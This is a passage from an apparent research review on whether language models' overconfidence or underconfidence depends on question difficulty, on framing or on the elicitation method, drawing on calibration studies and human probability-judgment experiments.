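Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the task is unusual. It is hard because death is unpredictable, and the radius in the prompt makes that difficulty easy to see. Most hard questions are hard because the model lacks some knowledge or skill, and nothing in the prompt indicates this.

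### Where the sign changes

Suppose that confidence depends on accuracy in a straight line:

$$\text{confidence} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{accuracy}.$$

The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly confidence responds. If $\beta = 1$, the error is the same at every difficulty. If $\beta = 0$, confidence never changes. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the signed gap:

$$G = \alpha - (1-\beta)\times \text{accuracy}.$$

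When $\beta$ is below 1, the gap shrinks as accuracy rises, and it reaches zero at

$$\text{accuracy}^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

The model is overconfident below this crossing point and underconfident above it. The two errors can cancel in a test that pools questions from both sides.

The two LifeEval results determine a line. Between them, confidence rose by 46.3 points while the true probability rose by 82.4, so $\beta$ = 46.3/82.4 ≈ 0.56. Then $\alpha$ = 34.2 − 0.56 × 9.6 ≈ 28.8 points, and the crossing point is 28.8/0.44, or about 66%. This is only an illustration, because any two points lie on a straight line and these two are averages over eleven quite different models.

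A better test is whether the line predicts confidence on other questions. For the SAT passages, where accuracy was 94.4%, it predicts 82% confidence, which is what the models stated. But its predictions are too low for SciQ (83%, against a stated 91%), BoolQ (75% against 92%) and the LSAT puzzles (62% against 84%). On BoolQ, it predicts underconfidence when the models were in fact overconfident. So the rule from LifeEval doesn't work as a formula for other questions, although confidence was again too high on the hardest questions and too low on the easiest.

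The algebra also shows how a model can look generally overconfident. If $\alpha$ is at least as large as $1-\beta$, the crossing point is at 100% or above, and no set of questions is easy enough to make the model underconfident. Overconfidence on a very hard test, like that of the small models on MMLU-Pro, is consistent with either view.

### Reasoning models and chat models

On LifeEval, overconfidence rose with difficulty much more slowly in the reasoning models (average slope 0.168) than in the chat models (0.732). Because the models' guesses were close to the best possible, this slope is roughly $1-\beta$, which means that confidence changed by about 83% of each change in difficulty in the reasoning models, but only about 27% in the chat models.

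The crossing points also differed. On straight lines with these slopes, Claude Sonnet 4 switches from overconfidence to underconfidence when the best possible guess has a 44% chance of being right. GPT-4o switches at 65% and Claude Haiku 3 at 84%, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stay slightly overconfident throughout. At 60%, Sonnet 4 would therefore be underconfident and Haiku 3 overconfident, so any stable rule would have to be specific to each model.

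Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. The life tables are public and were probably in the models' training data. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every response for signs that the model was using specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% from GPT-o3 and 35% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in no more than 10% from any other model. Those four models have four of the five lowest slopes.

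When Michael and colleagues kept only the responses with no such evidence, the average slopes hardly changed, at 0.197 and 0.728. But this left at most 45 questions each for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3, and GPT-o3's slope rose from 0.189 to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better example because 692 of its 751 responses remained, and its slope was still only 0.177.

However, Sonnet 3.7's good calibration on LifeEval didn't extend to logic. It solved 42% of the LSAT puzzles but stated a confidence of 81%, a gap of +39 points. At that accuracy, its LifeEval line gives a gap of one or two points. This is probably because a one-year radius makes a question obviously hard, while a logic puzzle the model will get wrong can look much like one it will get right.

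### Difficulty that a model can recognise

Newer models still tend to be more overconfident on harder tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 38 tasks, divided into a standard group and a hard group. All twelve had a larger gap between confidence and accuracy on the hard tasks, where the average gap was 42 points, compared with 20 on the standard tasks.

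| Model | Gap, standard tasks | Gap, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | +19.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | +10.2 | +34.0 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | +10.8 | +37.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +15.7 | +33.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +25.2 | +49.2 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | +40.8 | +62.9 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed sign, and its underconfidence on the standard tasks was slight. The signs aren't very reliable, because the models rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and Bhattacharyya and colleagues stretched each model's ratings to run from 0 to 1. A rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean the model expects to be right 80% of the time. The consistent rise is better evidence than the signs.

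Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can be very overconfident when they usually fail. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents averaged 77% confidence halfway through long tasks, although only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65%, so the agents had apparently learned something from how the work was going, but their confidence was still far above the success rate.

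*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of leading models, found that Anthropic's model was close to calibrated when the evidence it needed was easy to find and mildly overconfident when that evidence was buried, as the difficulty view predicts. OpenAI's model, by contrast, stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, a gap the audit calls large and stable.

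*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest exceptions. It tested 15 models on 200 new multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. The best-calibrated models were also underconfident on the unknowable questions, which should have been the hardest, although the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence on hard questions.

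The models typically gave 25% on these questions, the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, but were right more often. Their lack of knowledge was easy to detect, and the prompt had supplied a suitable number for it by defining 25 as a random guess. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated of the 15, was slightly underconfident here, though it was severely overconfident on questions about space and book wording.

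The hard-easy effect may therefore depend on difficulty that a model fails to detect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, supports this. The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but for the rest, their difficulty ratings had little to do with how often they succeeded. Such a model would lower its confidence on the few obviously hard questions but remain overconfident on the many moderately hard ones.

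Inconsistency in a model's answers can indicate a problem's difficulty better than its confidence does. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) defined difficulty as the share of other models that got a problem wrong. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, difficulty correlated at only about 0.25 with the uncertainty in a model's token probabilities. They then gave the model seven equivalent versions of each problem, for example reworded or translated into Chinese, and measured how often its answers disagreed. This disagreement correlated with difficulty at about 0.55. It also tracked difficulty on problems the model had solved in their original form, so it reflected more than the model's own mistakes.

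Bao and colleagues also found that difficulty for models correlated only weakly to moderately with difficulty for people (0.35 to 0.54). Labels such as "college" and "expert" are therefore a poor guide to a model's crossing point.

### Could noise produce the effect?

Psychologists have long argued over whether the hard-easy effect is a statistical artifact. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that random error can make a well-calibrated judge look both overconfident and underconfident.

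Suppose half of a model's answers have a 50% chance of being right and the other half have an 80% chance. The model's underlying judgment is perfect, but each number it reports is randomly 15 points too high or too low. Every answer reported at 95% then has an 80% chance of being right, and every answer reported at 35% has a 50% chance. The model looks overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, even though its average confidence in each half is correct.

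Sorting questions by their results can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of answering any question correctly and always states 75%. By luck, it gets 64% of one set of 25 questions right and 84% of another. A tester who calls the first set hard and the second easy will find the model overconfident by 11 points on the hard set and underconfident by 9 points on the easy one, because the same luck that makes a set look hard or easy also creates the gap between confidence and accuracy.

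LifeEval rules out both errors. Michael and colleagues chose the radius before the model answered and compared average confidence at each radius, so they did not sort the questions by confidence or by results. Luck can't affect the score, which is a probability from the life tables.

Noise can still bias the average report near the ends of the scale. When the true probability is 9.6%, a report can be at most 9.6 points too low but up to 90.4 points too high, so random errors tend to raise the average. Near 92%, they tend to lower it. This could explain part of the change from +24.6 to −11.5 points.

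Errors that are equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by any given amount can pull the average report towards 50% but never past it, so they can't explain the results of the least responsive models. Claude Haiku 3, for example, failed to respond to the radius. Its confidence averaged 80% and barely changed with difficulty, so it must have been far above 50% even on questions where the true probability was about 10%.

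Harvey (1997) made a more basic reply to the critics in psychology, that they seemed to be using "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one researchers had set out to explain. Michael and colleagues accept much of the statistical account. They think the hard-easy effect arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. But they doubt that this explains all overconfidence, since a model can also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that the knowledge is missing.

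### The same questions under different personas

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. Following Moore and Healy's method, they presented ten questions at a time and asked how many the model had answered correctly. They conclude that models show the hard-easy effect but respond less to difficulty than people do. They couldn't obtain Moore and Healy's questions, so the people and the models took different tests.

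GPT-4o's expected score on the expert chemistry questions was 69.4%, and its actual score was 38.9%. In high school biology, its expected score was 99.7% and its actual score was 94.8%. Between these two results, the expected score rose by 0.54 points for each point of actual score, almost the same slope as in the LifeEval illustration, but GPT-4o was overconfident on both. On that slope, its expected and actual scores would match only at about 105%, which is above the maximum possible score. A model's expected score can therefore change less than its actual score without the model becoming underconfident on easy questions.

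Xu and colleagues also asked for the estimate separately, without having the model answer the questions. GPT-4o's estimate for expert chemistry fell to 51.1%, while its accuracy was almost unchanged at 37.8%. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions, its separate estimate was 25%, compared with 78% under the usual method, and its accuracy was 36%. On an easier set of factual questions, the separate estimate was 75% and accuracy was 74%. GPT-4o was therefore underconfident on the harder set and well calibrated on the easier one, contrary to the difficulty view.

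They then assigned the models personas. The models gave higher estimates for an "expert" in the subject and lower ones for a "layman", but answered about equally well in either role. This is weaker evidence of a bias than it seems, because the request for an estimate described a person called A, an expert or a layman, and asked how many questions A could answer. It is sensible to expect more of an expert. The mistake, if there is one, is treating that estimate as the model's confidence in its own answers.

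The experiment with demographic personas doesn't have this problem, because the prompt gave the model a race, gender and age group and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet became underconfident under every persona, and more so when the persona was female, though their accuracy changed little. GPT-4o's estimates were much more even. The findings on race are harder to interpret, because Xu and colleagues describe Asian personas as more confident than others in one place and list them among the underconfident ones in another.

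The questions were equally hard under every persona, so difficulty can't explain these shifts. A persona can change the straight line's $\alpha$, and therefore the accuracy at which overconfidence turns into underconfidence.

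## The view that framing and salient cues set the direction

On the framing view, the direction of an error depends on which parts of a problem the wording brings to mind, so two descriptions with the same numbers and correct answer can lead to opposite errors. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on people, using problems with a known correct answer.

### Urns and taxicabs

In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) gave online participants a problem about two urns. Urn A contains 80% green balls and 20% blue, and urn B contains 20% green and 80% blue. A computer picks urn A with 25% probability and urn B with 75%, then draws a ball from the urn it picked. The ball is green, and participants are asked how likely it is to have come from urn A.

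The 25% is the base rate, the probability of urn A before anyone sees the ball. The 80% is the likelihood, the chance of a green ball if the urn is A. Bayes' theorem combines them:

$$P(A\mid\text{green})=\frac{0.25\times 0.80}{0.25\times 0.80+0.75\times 0.20}=\frac{0.20}{0.35}\approx 57\%.$$

Another group read a story with the same numbers. In a city where 25% of the taxicabs are green and 75% are blue, a witness to a hit-and-run accident reports that the cab was green. A test shows that this witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the cab was green is again 57%.

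The average answer to the urn problem was 52%, so participants reacted slightly too little to the evidence. In the taxicab version, many more people answered around 80%, and the average was too high.

The averages are misleading because hardly anyone gave an answer close to them. In the urn problem, many answers were exactly 25%, 50% or 80%. A group split evenly between 25% and 80% would average 52.5%, which looks like mild caution even though half the group ignored the evidence and half ignored the base rate.

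These are errors in how people update their beliefs. They don't show that people's confidence in their own answers would change from too low to too high in the same way.

### A model of selective attention

In Bordalo and colleagues' model, a person thinks about each of two hypotheses in terms of a few salient features and uses only the statistics attached to those features. The person then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. Each pattern of attention leads to a particular answer.

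| Features the person attends to | Answer | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Which urn the computer picked | 25% | 0.50 |
| The colour of the ball | 80% | 0.60 |
| Whether the ball matches its urn's main colour | 80% | 0.60 |
| Both the urn and the colour | 57% | 0.14 |
| None of these | 50% | 0.00 |

Contrast is one of two things that make a feature salient. It measures how sharply a feature favours one hypothesis over the other. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities the person would give the two hypotheses before scaling, then

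$$C=\frac{|P_1-P_2|}{P_1+P_2}.$$

The contrast for the colour of the ball is (0.80 − 0.20)/(0.80 + 0.20) = 0.60. Attending to both the urn and the colour gives the right answer, but its contrast is only 0.14 because the base rate favours urn B, the colour favours urn A, and they nearly cancel out. This helps explain why so few people combine the base rate with the colour.

Prominence, the other source of salience, is how strongly the description draws attention to a feature, regardless of the feature's relevance. The question in the urn problem is about "A" versus "B", which makes the choice of urn prominent. The taxicab story describes how often the witness is right, which makes the match between the report and the cab prominent. In the model, people use whichever set of features has the highest total of contrast, prominence and a random term that varies from person to person.

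Contrast can be calculated from the numbers in the problem, but no formula gives the prominence of a phrase. The model would be untestable if researchers could attribute any effect of wording to a change in prominence after seeing the result. Bordalo and colleagues therefore measured attention separately, by asking participants to explain their answers in their own words and to select the features they had considered from a list. Those who selected only the urn were 42 percentage points more likely to answer with the base rate. Participants may have selected the feature that fitted the answer they had just given, but their own explanations also helped predict their answers.

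### Changing one cue at a time

The taxicab story differs from the urn problem in many ways, and readers may draw on what they know about courts and witnesses. A cleaner test kept the urns but renamed them the "Green Jar" and the "Blue Jar". It also replaced the list of each jar's contents with a statement that the marble matched the colour of its jar about 80% of the time. The ratio of answers at the likelihood to answers at the base rate was 0.8 with the original wording and 2.2 with the new wording.

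Bordalo and colleagues also made the witness less prominent by calling him "very unreliable" because he was right "only about 80% of the time". More people then answered with the base rate, and fewer with 80%. This is weaker evidence because participants could reasonably take "very unreliable" as further information about the witness.

To test contrast, the researchers set the base rate at 15% and strengthened the evidence by raising the likelihood from 70% to 90%. This made more people neglect the base rate: the share who answered with the likelihood rose from 15.5% to 22.8%, and the share who answered with the base rate fell from 32.8% to 23.4%. The share close to the correct answer, which combines the two, did not rise.

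More evidence did not improve people's answers either. After two green balls, the probability of urn A should be 84%, but the average answer was 52.6%. After five green balls and four blue ones, the correct answer is 57%, the same as after a single green ball, but the share of people who answered with the base rate rose from 26.5% with one ball to 39.8% with nine.

Leaving an alternative out of the question can create a new error. When the question asked how likely the ball was to have come from urn A, without mentioning urn B, the share of people who answered 20% rose from 7.3% to 19.2%. That answer is the chance that a ball is both green and from urn A (0.25 × 0.80). It is lower than the 25% base rate, even though a green ball is evidence for urn A. These people did not compare it with the 15% chance that a ball is both green and from urn B.

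Psychologists have long known that people do better on probability problems that give counts or shares of the whole (such as 20 green balls from urn A and 15 from urn B) instead of base rates and likelihoods. Bordalo and colleagues found the same improvement when the question mentioned both urns. When the question left out urn B, 20% became the most common answer.

### Do people make the same error twice?

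Bordalo and colleagues also gave each person several problems. People who answered one problem with the base rate were more likely to answer a similar problem with the base rate, and likewise for the likelihood. But much of the difference between the urn and taxicab results came from people who used the base rate for the urns and switched to the likelihood for the taxicabs.

A researcher who used only urn problems could therefore conclude from the repeated errors that underreaction is a stable trait of certain people. Adding the taxicab problem would show many of the same people overreacting. This result suggests that people respond to each kind of description by a stable rule, but not that they err in a stable direction.

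Research on people's confidence in their own answers has produced similarly mixed results. In *Overconfidence*, Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) used methods designed to separate real effects from the effects of random error. They found little general overconfidence when people chose between two answers, but a great deal when they gave a range they thought would contain the true value. The direction of the error also varied with the subject of the questions but not with their difficulty, which counts against the difficulty view, at least for people. Some individuals were consistently more overconfident than others.

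Giving a range and choosing between two answers are different tasks, so the difference in their results is not purely an effect of framing. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, come closer to isolating framing by having people estimate their score on a test and then express their certainty about that estimate with a rating, a bet, a range and a set of probabilities for the possible scores. The four measures had an average correlation of only 0.11, compared with 0.46 in a simulation of people with coherent beliefs and similar amounts of noise. Someone who seems sure on one measure may seem unsure on another. When the researchers repeated a single measure of overprecision after a week or ten months, the correlation between the two results was between 0.4 and 0.5.

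### Predictions for language models

This view mainly predicts that changing which details are prominent should shift a language model's estimates, even when the facts and the correct answer stay the same. A general disposition would produce an error in the same direction with either wording. The difficulty view predicts little change unless the new wording makes the problem harder.

The direction of the shift should also depend on the cue. Wording that highlights the evidence should move the estimate towards what the evidence alone suggests, and wording that highlights the base rate should move it towards the base rate. If estimates move in directions unrelated to the cue, the model is sensitive to wording in some other way.

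Changing the cue can reverse the error only if the correct answer lies between the two estimates. In the urn problem, the correct answer of 57% lies between the estimates of 25% and 80%. If the computer instead picks urn A 75% of the time, the probability of urn A after a green ball is 0.60/0.65, or about 92%. Someone who uses only the base rate answers 75%, and someone who uses only the likelihood answers 80%. Both are too low, so the cue can change the size of the error but not its direction. Reversals should therefore occur when the base rate and the evidence point in opposite directions, and a good experiment would include problems where they conflict and problems where they agree.

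If a model behaves as people do, its repeated answers to one problem should also cluster around 25% and 80%, with few in between. A study that reports only the average would not show these clusters.

When a model judges its confidence in an answer, the prompt supplies no statistics, so the base rate and the evidence need analogues. The closest analogue to a base rate is how often the model gets such questions right, and the closest to evidence is how convincing its particular answer seems. A prompt that highlights the answer might then produce overconfidence, while one that highlights the model's record might reduce overconfidence or even cause underconfidence.

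The SimpleQA result from Xu and colleagues fits this idea, since GPT-4o overestimated its score when it answered the questions and underestimated it when it didn't. But answering the questions changes the task as well as which cues are salient, so the result is only suggestive.

### Would the human mechanism carry over?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they make some of the same errors. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that giving frequencies reduces this neglect in models, as it does in people. These similarities are some reason to expect that the neglect has the same cause in both.

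Models also seem to be consistent in which information they treat as important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words, on the assumption that shorter summaries would keep the most salient information. Each model made very similar choices from one run to the next. But these choices had an average correlation of only 0.24 with experts' ratings of importance, hardly better than the 0.22 for random selection. The experts often disagreed with one another, which limits how high the correlation could be.

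A phrase that catches people's attention may therefore have little effect on a model, or the reverse. Asking the model to rate how important information is would not reliably show which cues affect it, since the models' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the choices in their summaries. Researchers would have to change one cue at a time and measure how the estimate changes.

Larger and newer models also do better on the kind of problem that Bordalo and colleagues used. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from 2023 and 2024 classic psychology questions, ten of them about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Today's models are far more capable and would probably do well on these questions, but the questions are famous,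 so models may have learned the answers from their training data.

Greater capability made the models less human in some respects, but on questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, the larger models' answers were more like people's. The visual salience of a stock's price chart also influenced larger models more than smaller ones when they decided how much to invest. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible. Stated confidence is a belief, but the same training may also inflate it, so confidence could follow either pattern.

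Findings differ on how closely models follow Bayes' theorem when they update their beliefs. *BASIL* (2025) cites a finding that models depart further from it than people do. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models approximate it well by default but still deviate in predictable ways, even when prompted to follow it.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) concludes that people, GPT-4o and Claude all update accurately, despite significant deviations from Bayes' theorem. The test was easy for the models because, in at least 95% of cases, they treated the evidence as impossible under one of the two hypotheses. The other hypothesis is then certain whatever the base rate, so a model that ignored base rates would still get the right answer.

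There is also a difference in how people and models can work. Bordalo and colleagues base their account on the limits of human attention, which make it hard to keep every relevant feature in mind. A language model can write out all the numbers and calculate the answer step by step. (Most language models use an operation called "attention", which controls how much each word affects the processing of the others, but it isn't the same thing as human attention.)

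The human errors are therefore least likely to carry over to problems like the urns, where the prompt gives every number the model needs. They are more likely to appear in a model's confidence in its own answer. A model asked for the capital of Australia is given no base rate to use in Bayes' theorem, so its confidence may depend more on whatever the prompt makes prominent.

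## Whether changing the request changes the direction

Of the three views, only the framing view expects the direction of the error to change when researchers ask the same questions and change only the request. A new request can affect both terms of the signed gap:

$$\Delta G = \Delta(\text{mean confidence}) - \Delta(\text{accuracy}).$$

The cleanest test holds both the questions and the answers fixed, so accuracy can't change. The gap between confidence and accuracy then changes by exactly as much as confidence does, and it reverses sign only if confidence moves by more than the original gap.

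### The same answers, above and below their accuracy

Kim and Kang ran this test on token confidence, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets covering trivia, science, common misconceptions and general knowledge. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 answers. The prompt, from Tian and colleagues, asked for a short guess and the probability that it was right. Kim and Kang then kept each answer, its grade and its stated probability fixed, and changed only the text before the answer.

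Mean token confidence was 14.9% in the bare version, where only the question and the word "Answer:" came before the answer, and 73.2% in the full version, where the answer followed the prompt that had produced it. Token confidence was below accuracy in the bare version and above it in the full version for 18 of the 20 combinations. For the other two, it was above accuracy in both versions.

The average expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show this, since it was 0.309 with the bare prompt and 0.308 with the full one. The ECE of individual combinations changed by 0.287 on average, but the increases and decreases almost cancelled out. The full prompt usually improved calibration where accuracy was above 50% and never did where it was below 50%, because the full prompt's 73% is closer to a high accuracy and the bare prompt's 15% is closer to a low one.

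The average gap reversed from about −29 points to about +29. I estimated this from the ECE figures. The average gap can't be larger than the ECE in either direction, so average accuracy was between 73.2 − 30.8 = 42.4% and 14.9 + 30.9 = 45.8%. With roughly 1,000 answers in each combination, sampling error in the accuracy is only about three points either way.

This reversal applies only to token confidence. Kim and Kang held verbalized confidence fixed, so their main test can't show whether a different request would have changed it. The stated probabilities exceeded accuracy in all 15 combinations outside the misconceptions set. A model could therefore look overconfident by its stated probabilities and underconfident by its token probabilities on the same answers.

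### An instruction to be brief

Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time to find out which part mattered. The gaps below are based on an assumed accuracy of 44%, the middle of the possible range.

| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | Approximate signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 18.5% | −26 |
| + an instruction to give only a short guess | 56.2% | +12 |
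| + the rest of the prompt's layout | 60.8% | +17 |
| + the request for a probability | 61.2% | +17 |
| "Guess:" instead of "Answer:" before the answer | 73.2% | +29 |

Adding an instruction to answer briefly changes the sign of the average gap, while the prompt still doesn't mention confidence. The size of each change's effect depends on the order in which the changes are made. When "Guess:" came before the answer throughout, asking for a probability added 7 points instead of 0.4.

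The instruction probably matters because token confidence is the probability of a particular wording. When asked for the capital of Australia with no instruction about format, a chat model may be about to write "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The probability that its answer starts with "Canberra" is then low, even if the model would name no other city. An instruction to give only the guess rules out the longer sentence and so raises the probability of the single word.

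Two other results fit this explanation. In a multiple-choice version, where both prompts asked for just a letter, changing the prompt altered the ECE by less than 0.06 in four of the five models (all but Qwen3.5-9B). After the bare question, token confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.57, compared with 0.76 after the full prompt), as would be expected if it reflected wording more than correctness.

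Part of the rise has another cause. The models had picked these answers under the full prompt because they were the most probable continuation there, so their token confidence in that setting was bound to be high. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, which the same models had given when asked only for a short guess. Mean token confidence in those rose from 15.7% after the bare question to 54.5% after the full prompt. The rise is smaller, but it still crosses 44%. (About 40% of these answers were identical to the originals, so the check isn't fully independent.)

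The experiment is therefore very strong evidence that the direction of a token-based measurement depends on the protocol. It is much weaker evidence that the model's assessment of its answer changed, because a low probability for one wording does not necessarily indicate low confidence in the fact.

Kim and Kang also made one test of verbalized confidence that bears on framing. They gave the models correct trivia answers in two accepted forms, such as a full name and an alias, and asked for the probability that each was right. Stated confidence was 11.4 points higher for the dataset's main form than for the first alias on its list. The main form was usually how the models themselves would have written the answer, so familiarity may explain the difference. This test can't produce a reversal, because every answer was correct and any confidence below 100% was too low. (Whether it matters who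 gave the answer is a separate question.)

### Warnings that information may be missing

A warning about missing information is a more direct attempt to lower stated confidence. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (*When Confidence Fails*, 2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They tested each question without a warning and with each of three increasingly strong warnings. The mildest said some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest said the information might not be enough for a certain diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if unsure. The questions, options and correct answers stayed the same.

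| Model | Gap, no warning | Gap, strongest warning | Change in mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.9 | −3.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o | +12.5 | +9.1 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | +15.8 | +14.5 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +19.5 | +17.8 | −4.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +48.9 | +47.5 | −1.6 |

No model switched between overconfidence and underconfidence under any of the warnings. Mean confidence was lower with the strongest warning than with no warning in all five models, as the framing view predicts, but by only one to four points. More than half of the reduction in GPT-4o's gap between confidence and accuracy came from a small rise in accuracy. GPT-5's underconfidence is also slight. With 500 questions, sampling error is about three points either way, so GPT-5 is clearly underconfident only under the strongest warning.

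Mean confidence fell only slightly under the strongest warning, but the share of GPT-4o-mini's answers that were both wrong and given with high confidence fell from 24.8% without a warning to 16.2%. The warning therefore moved a fair number of wrong answers below the threshold for high confidence.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models failed to take in the signs of uncertainty. But the warnings were vague, and the questions were complete. Accuracy barely changed, so a well-calibrated model would have been right to keep its confidence about the same. A large drop in confidence would have brought the overconfident models closer to calibration, but only by coincidence, because the warnings gave no real reason for it.

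In another test, they actually removed the correct option and replaced it with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, while its mean confidence was 69%. The gap between its confidence and accuracy rose from −2 points to +50.

That change is not an effect of framing, because the correct answer changed and the questions became much harder. The scoring is also questionable. The questions still contained enough information to determine the answer, but the answer was no longer on the list, so a model that noticed this could reasonably reject "insufficient information." "None of the above" would have been a fairer option.

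Small models answering hard questions have also stayed overconfident when the request for confidence itself changed. All five models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* were overconfident whether they were asked for a decimal or a percentage. In one of the 3-billion-parameter models that Zhao and colleagues studied, six to eight of the ten components most responsible for inflated confidence remained in the top ten under three other wordings.

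### The response scale

Changing the scale on which a model reports its confidence could turn overconfidence into underconfidence through arithmetic alone. Suppose a model writes "90" out of habit and gets 80% of its answers right. On a scale from 0 to 100, it is overconfident by 10 points. Now suppose the scale runs from 60 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty). To compare the scales, a researcher converts each report to a share of the available range, so 90 becomes (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 75%. If the model still writes "90", it is underconfident by 5 points.

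Dai and Wang (*Beyond 0–100*, 2026) tested several such scales on six main models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the reports stayed bunched near the top. When it ran from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's reports fell clearly outside the permitted range.

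A scale from 0 to 20 gave the best results. Compared with the 0-to-100 scale, it reduced ECE by 0.02 to 0.04 in every main model and slightly improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. But ECE measures only the size of miscalibration, so these results don't show whether any scale reversed its direction.

The improvement in ECE may also be largely due to how the answers were binned. When reports cluster on a few numbers, ECE depends heavily on where the bin boundaries fall. Dai and Wang recalculated the ECE for two models on the general knowledge questions, using bins that each held the same number of answers. For GPT-5.2, the change of scale had reduced the ordinary ECE from 0.082 to 0.054, but the recalculated ECE fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. Llama-4-Maverick showed the same pattern. The signed gap would have avoided this problem because it uses no bins, and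 it would also have shown the direction.

Coarser scales can also make estimates less accurate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave four models probability problems with a known Bayesian answer. Scales from 0 to 13 and from 0 to 15 increased the average error by 7 to 12 points compared with a scale from 0 to 100. However, the models were estimating the probability in the problem instead of rating their own answers. Converting a calculated 57% to 7.4 out of 13 is an extra step that a model can easily get wrong, and a rough confidence rating doesn't require it.

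### Asking for several estimates

People who guess the same quantity several times can often improve their accuracy by averaging the guesses. Jhang tested whether language models also benefit from giving several estimates. The same four models were asked for one estimate, one estimate after working through the arithmetic, several estimates, or several estimates with a weight for each.

Other problems, besides the Bayesian ones, combined the results of two groups. Each had two versions, one giving the groups' success rates and the other their failure rates, and both asked for the overall chance of success. The correct answer was the same in both, so any difference between the two estimates was an effect of framing. The table gives all results in percentage points.

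| Request | Average error, Bayesian problems | Average error, paired problems | Difference between paired versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several weighted estimates | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

On the Bayesian problems, asking for several estimates with weights increased the error by 2.75 points compared with asking for several without weights, and by 5.46 points compared with asking for a single estimate. The error increased because the models produced worse estimates when the prompt asked for weights. Applying the models' weights to a set of estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points compared with a plain average.

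On the paired problems, by contrast, asking for several estimates worked much better than asking for one, with or without weights. So the same request can increase the error on one kind of problem and reduce it on another. When the model worked through the arithmetic, both the error and the effect of framing nearly disappeared, as expected when the prompt supplies every number the model needs.

These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. If the two versions of each paired problem had always led to errors in opposite directions, the single estimates would have differed by twice the average error, or about 16 points. They differed by 9, so in some pairs both errors were probably in the same direction.

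Another of Jhang's experiments does show a direction. The prompt told the model that an event had happened and then asked how likely the event was, so the correct answer was 100% and any error had to be an underestimate. Asking for several weighted estimates instead of one lowered the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 10.7 points on average, but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 4.2 points. The effect of this change on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

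### Forecasts inside a story

The best candidate for a reversal in models' written probabilities comes from forecasting. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and another 130 as a check. The models forecast each question five times under each of two prompts, with the same news summaries.

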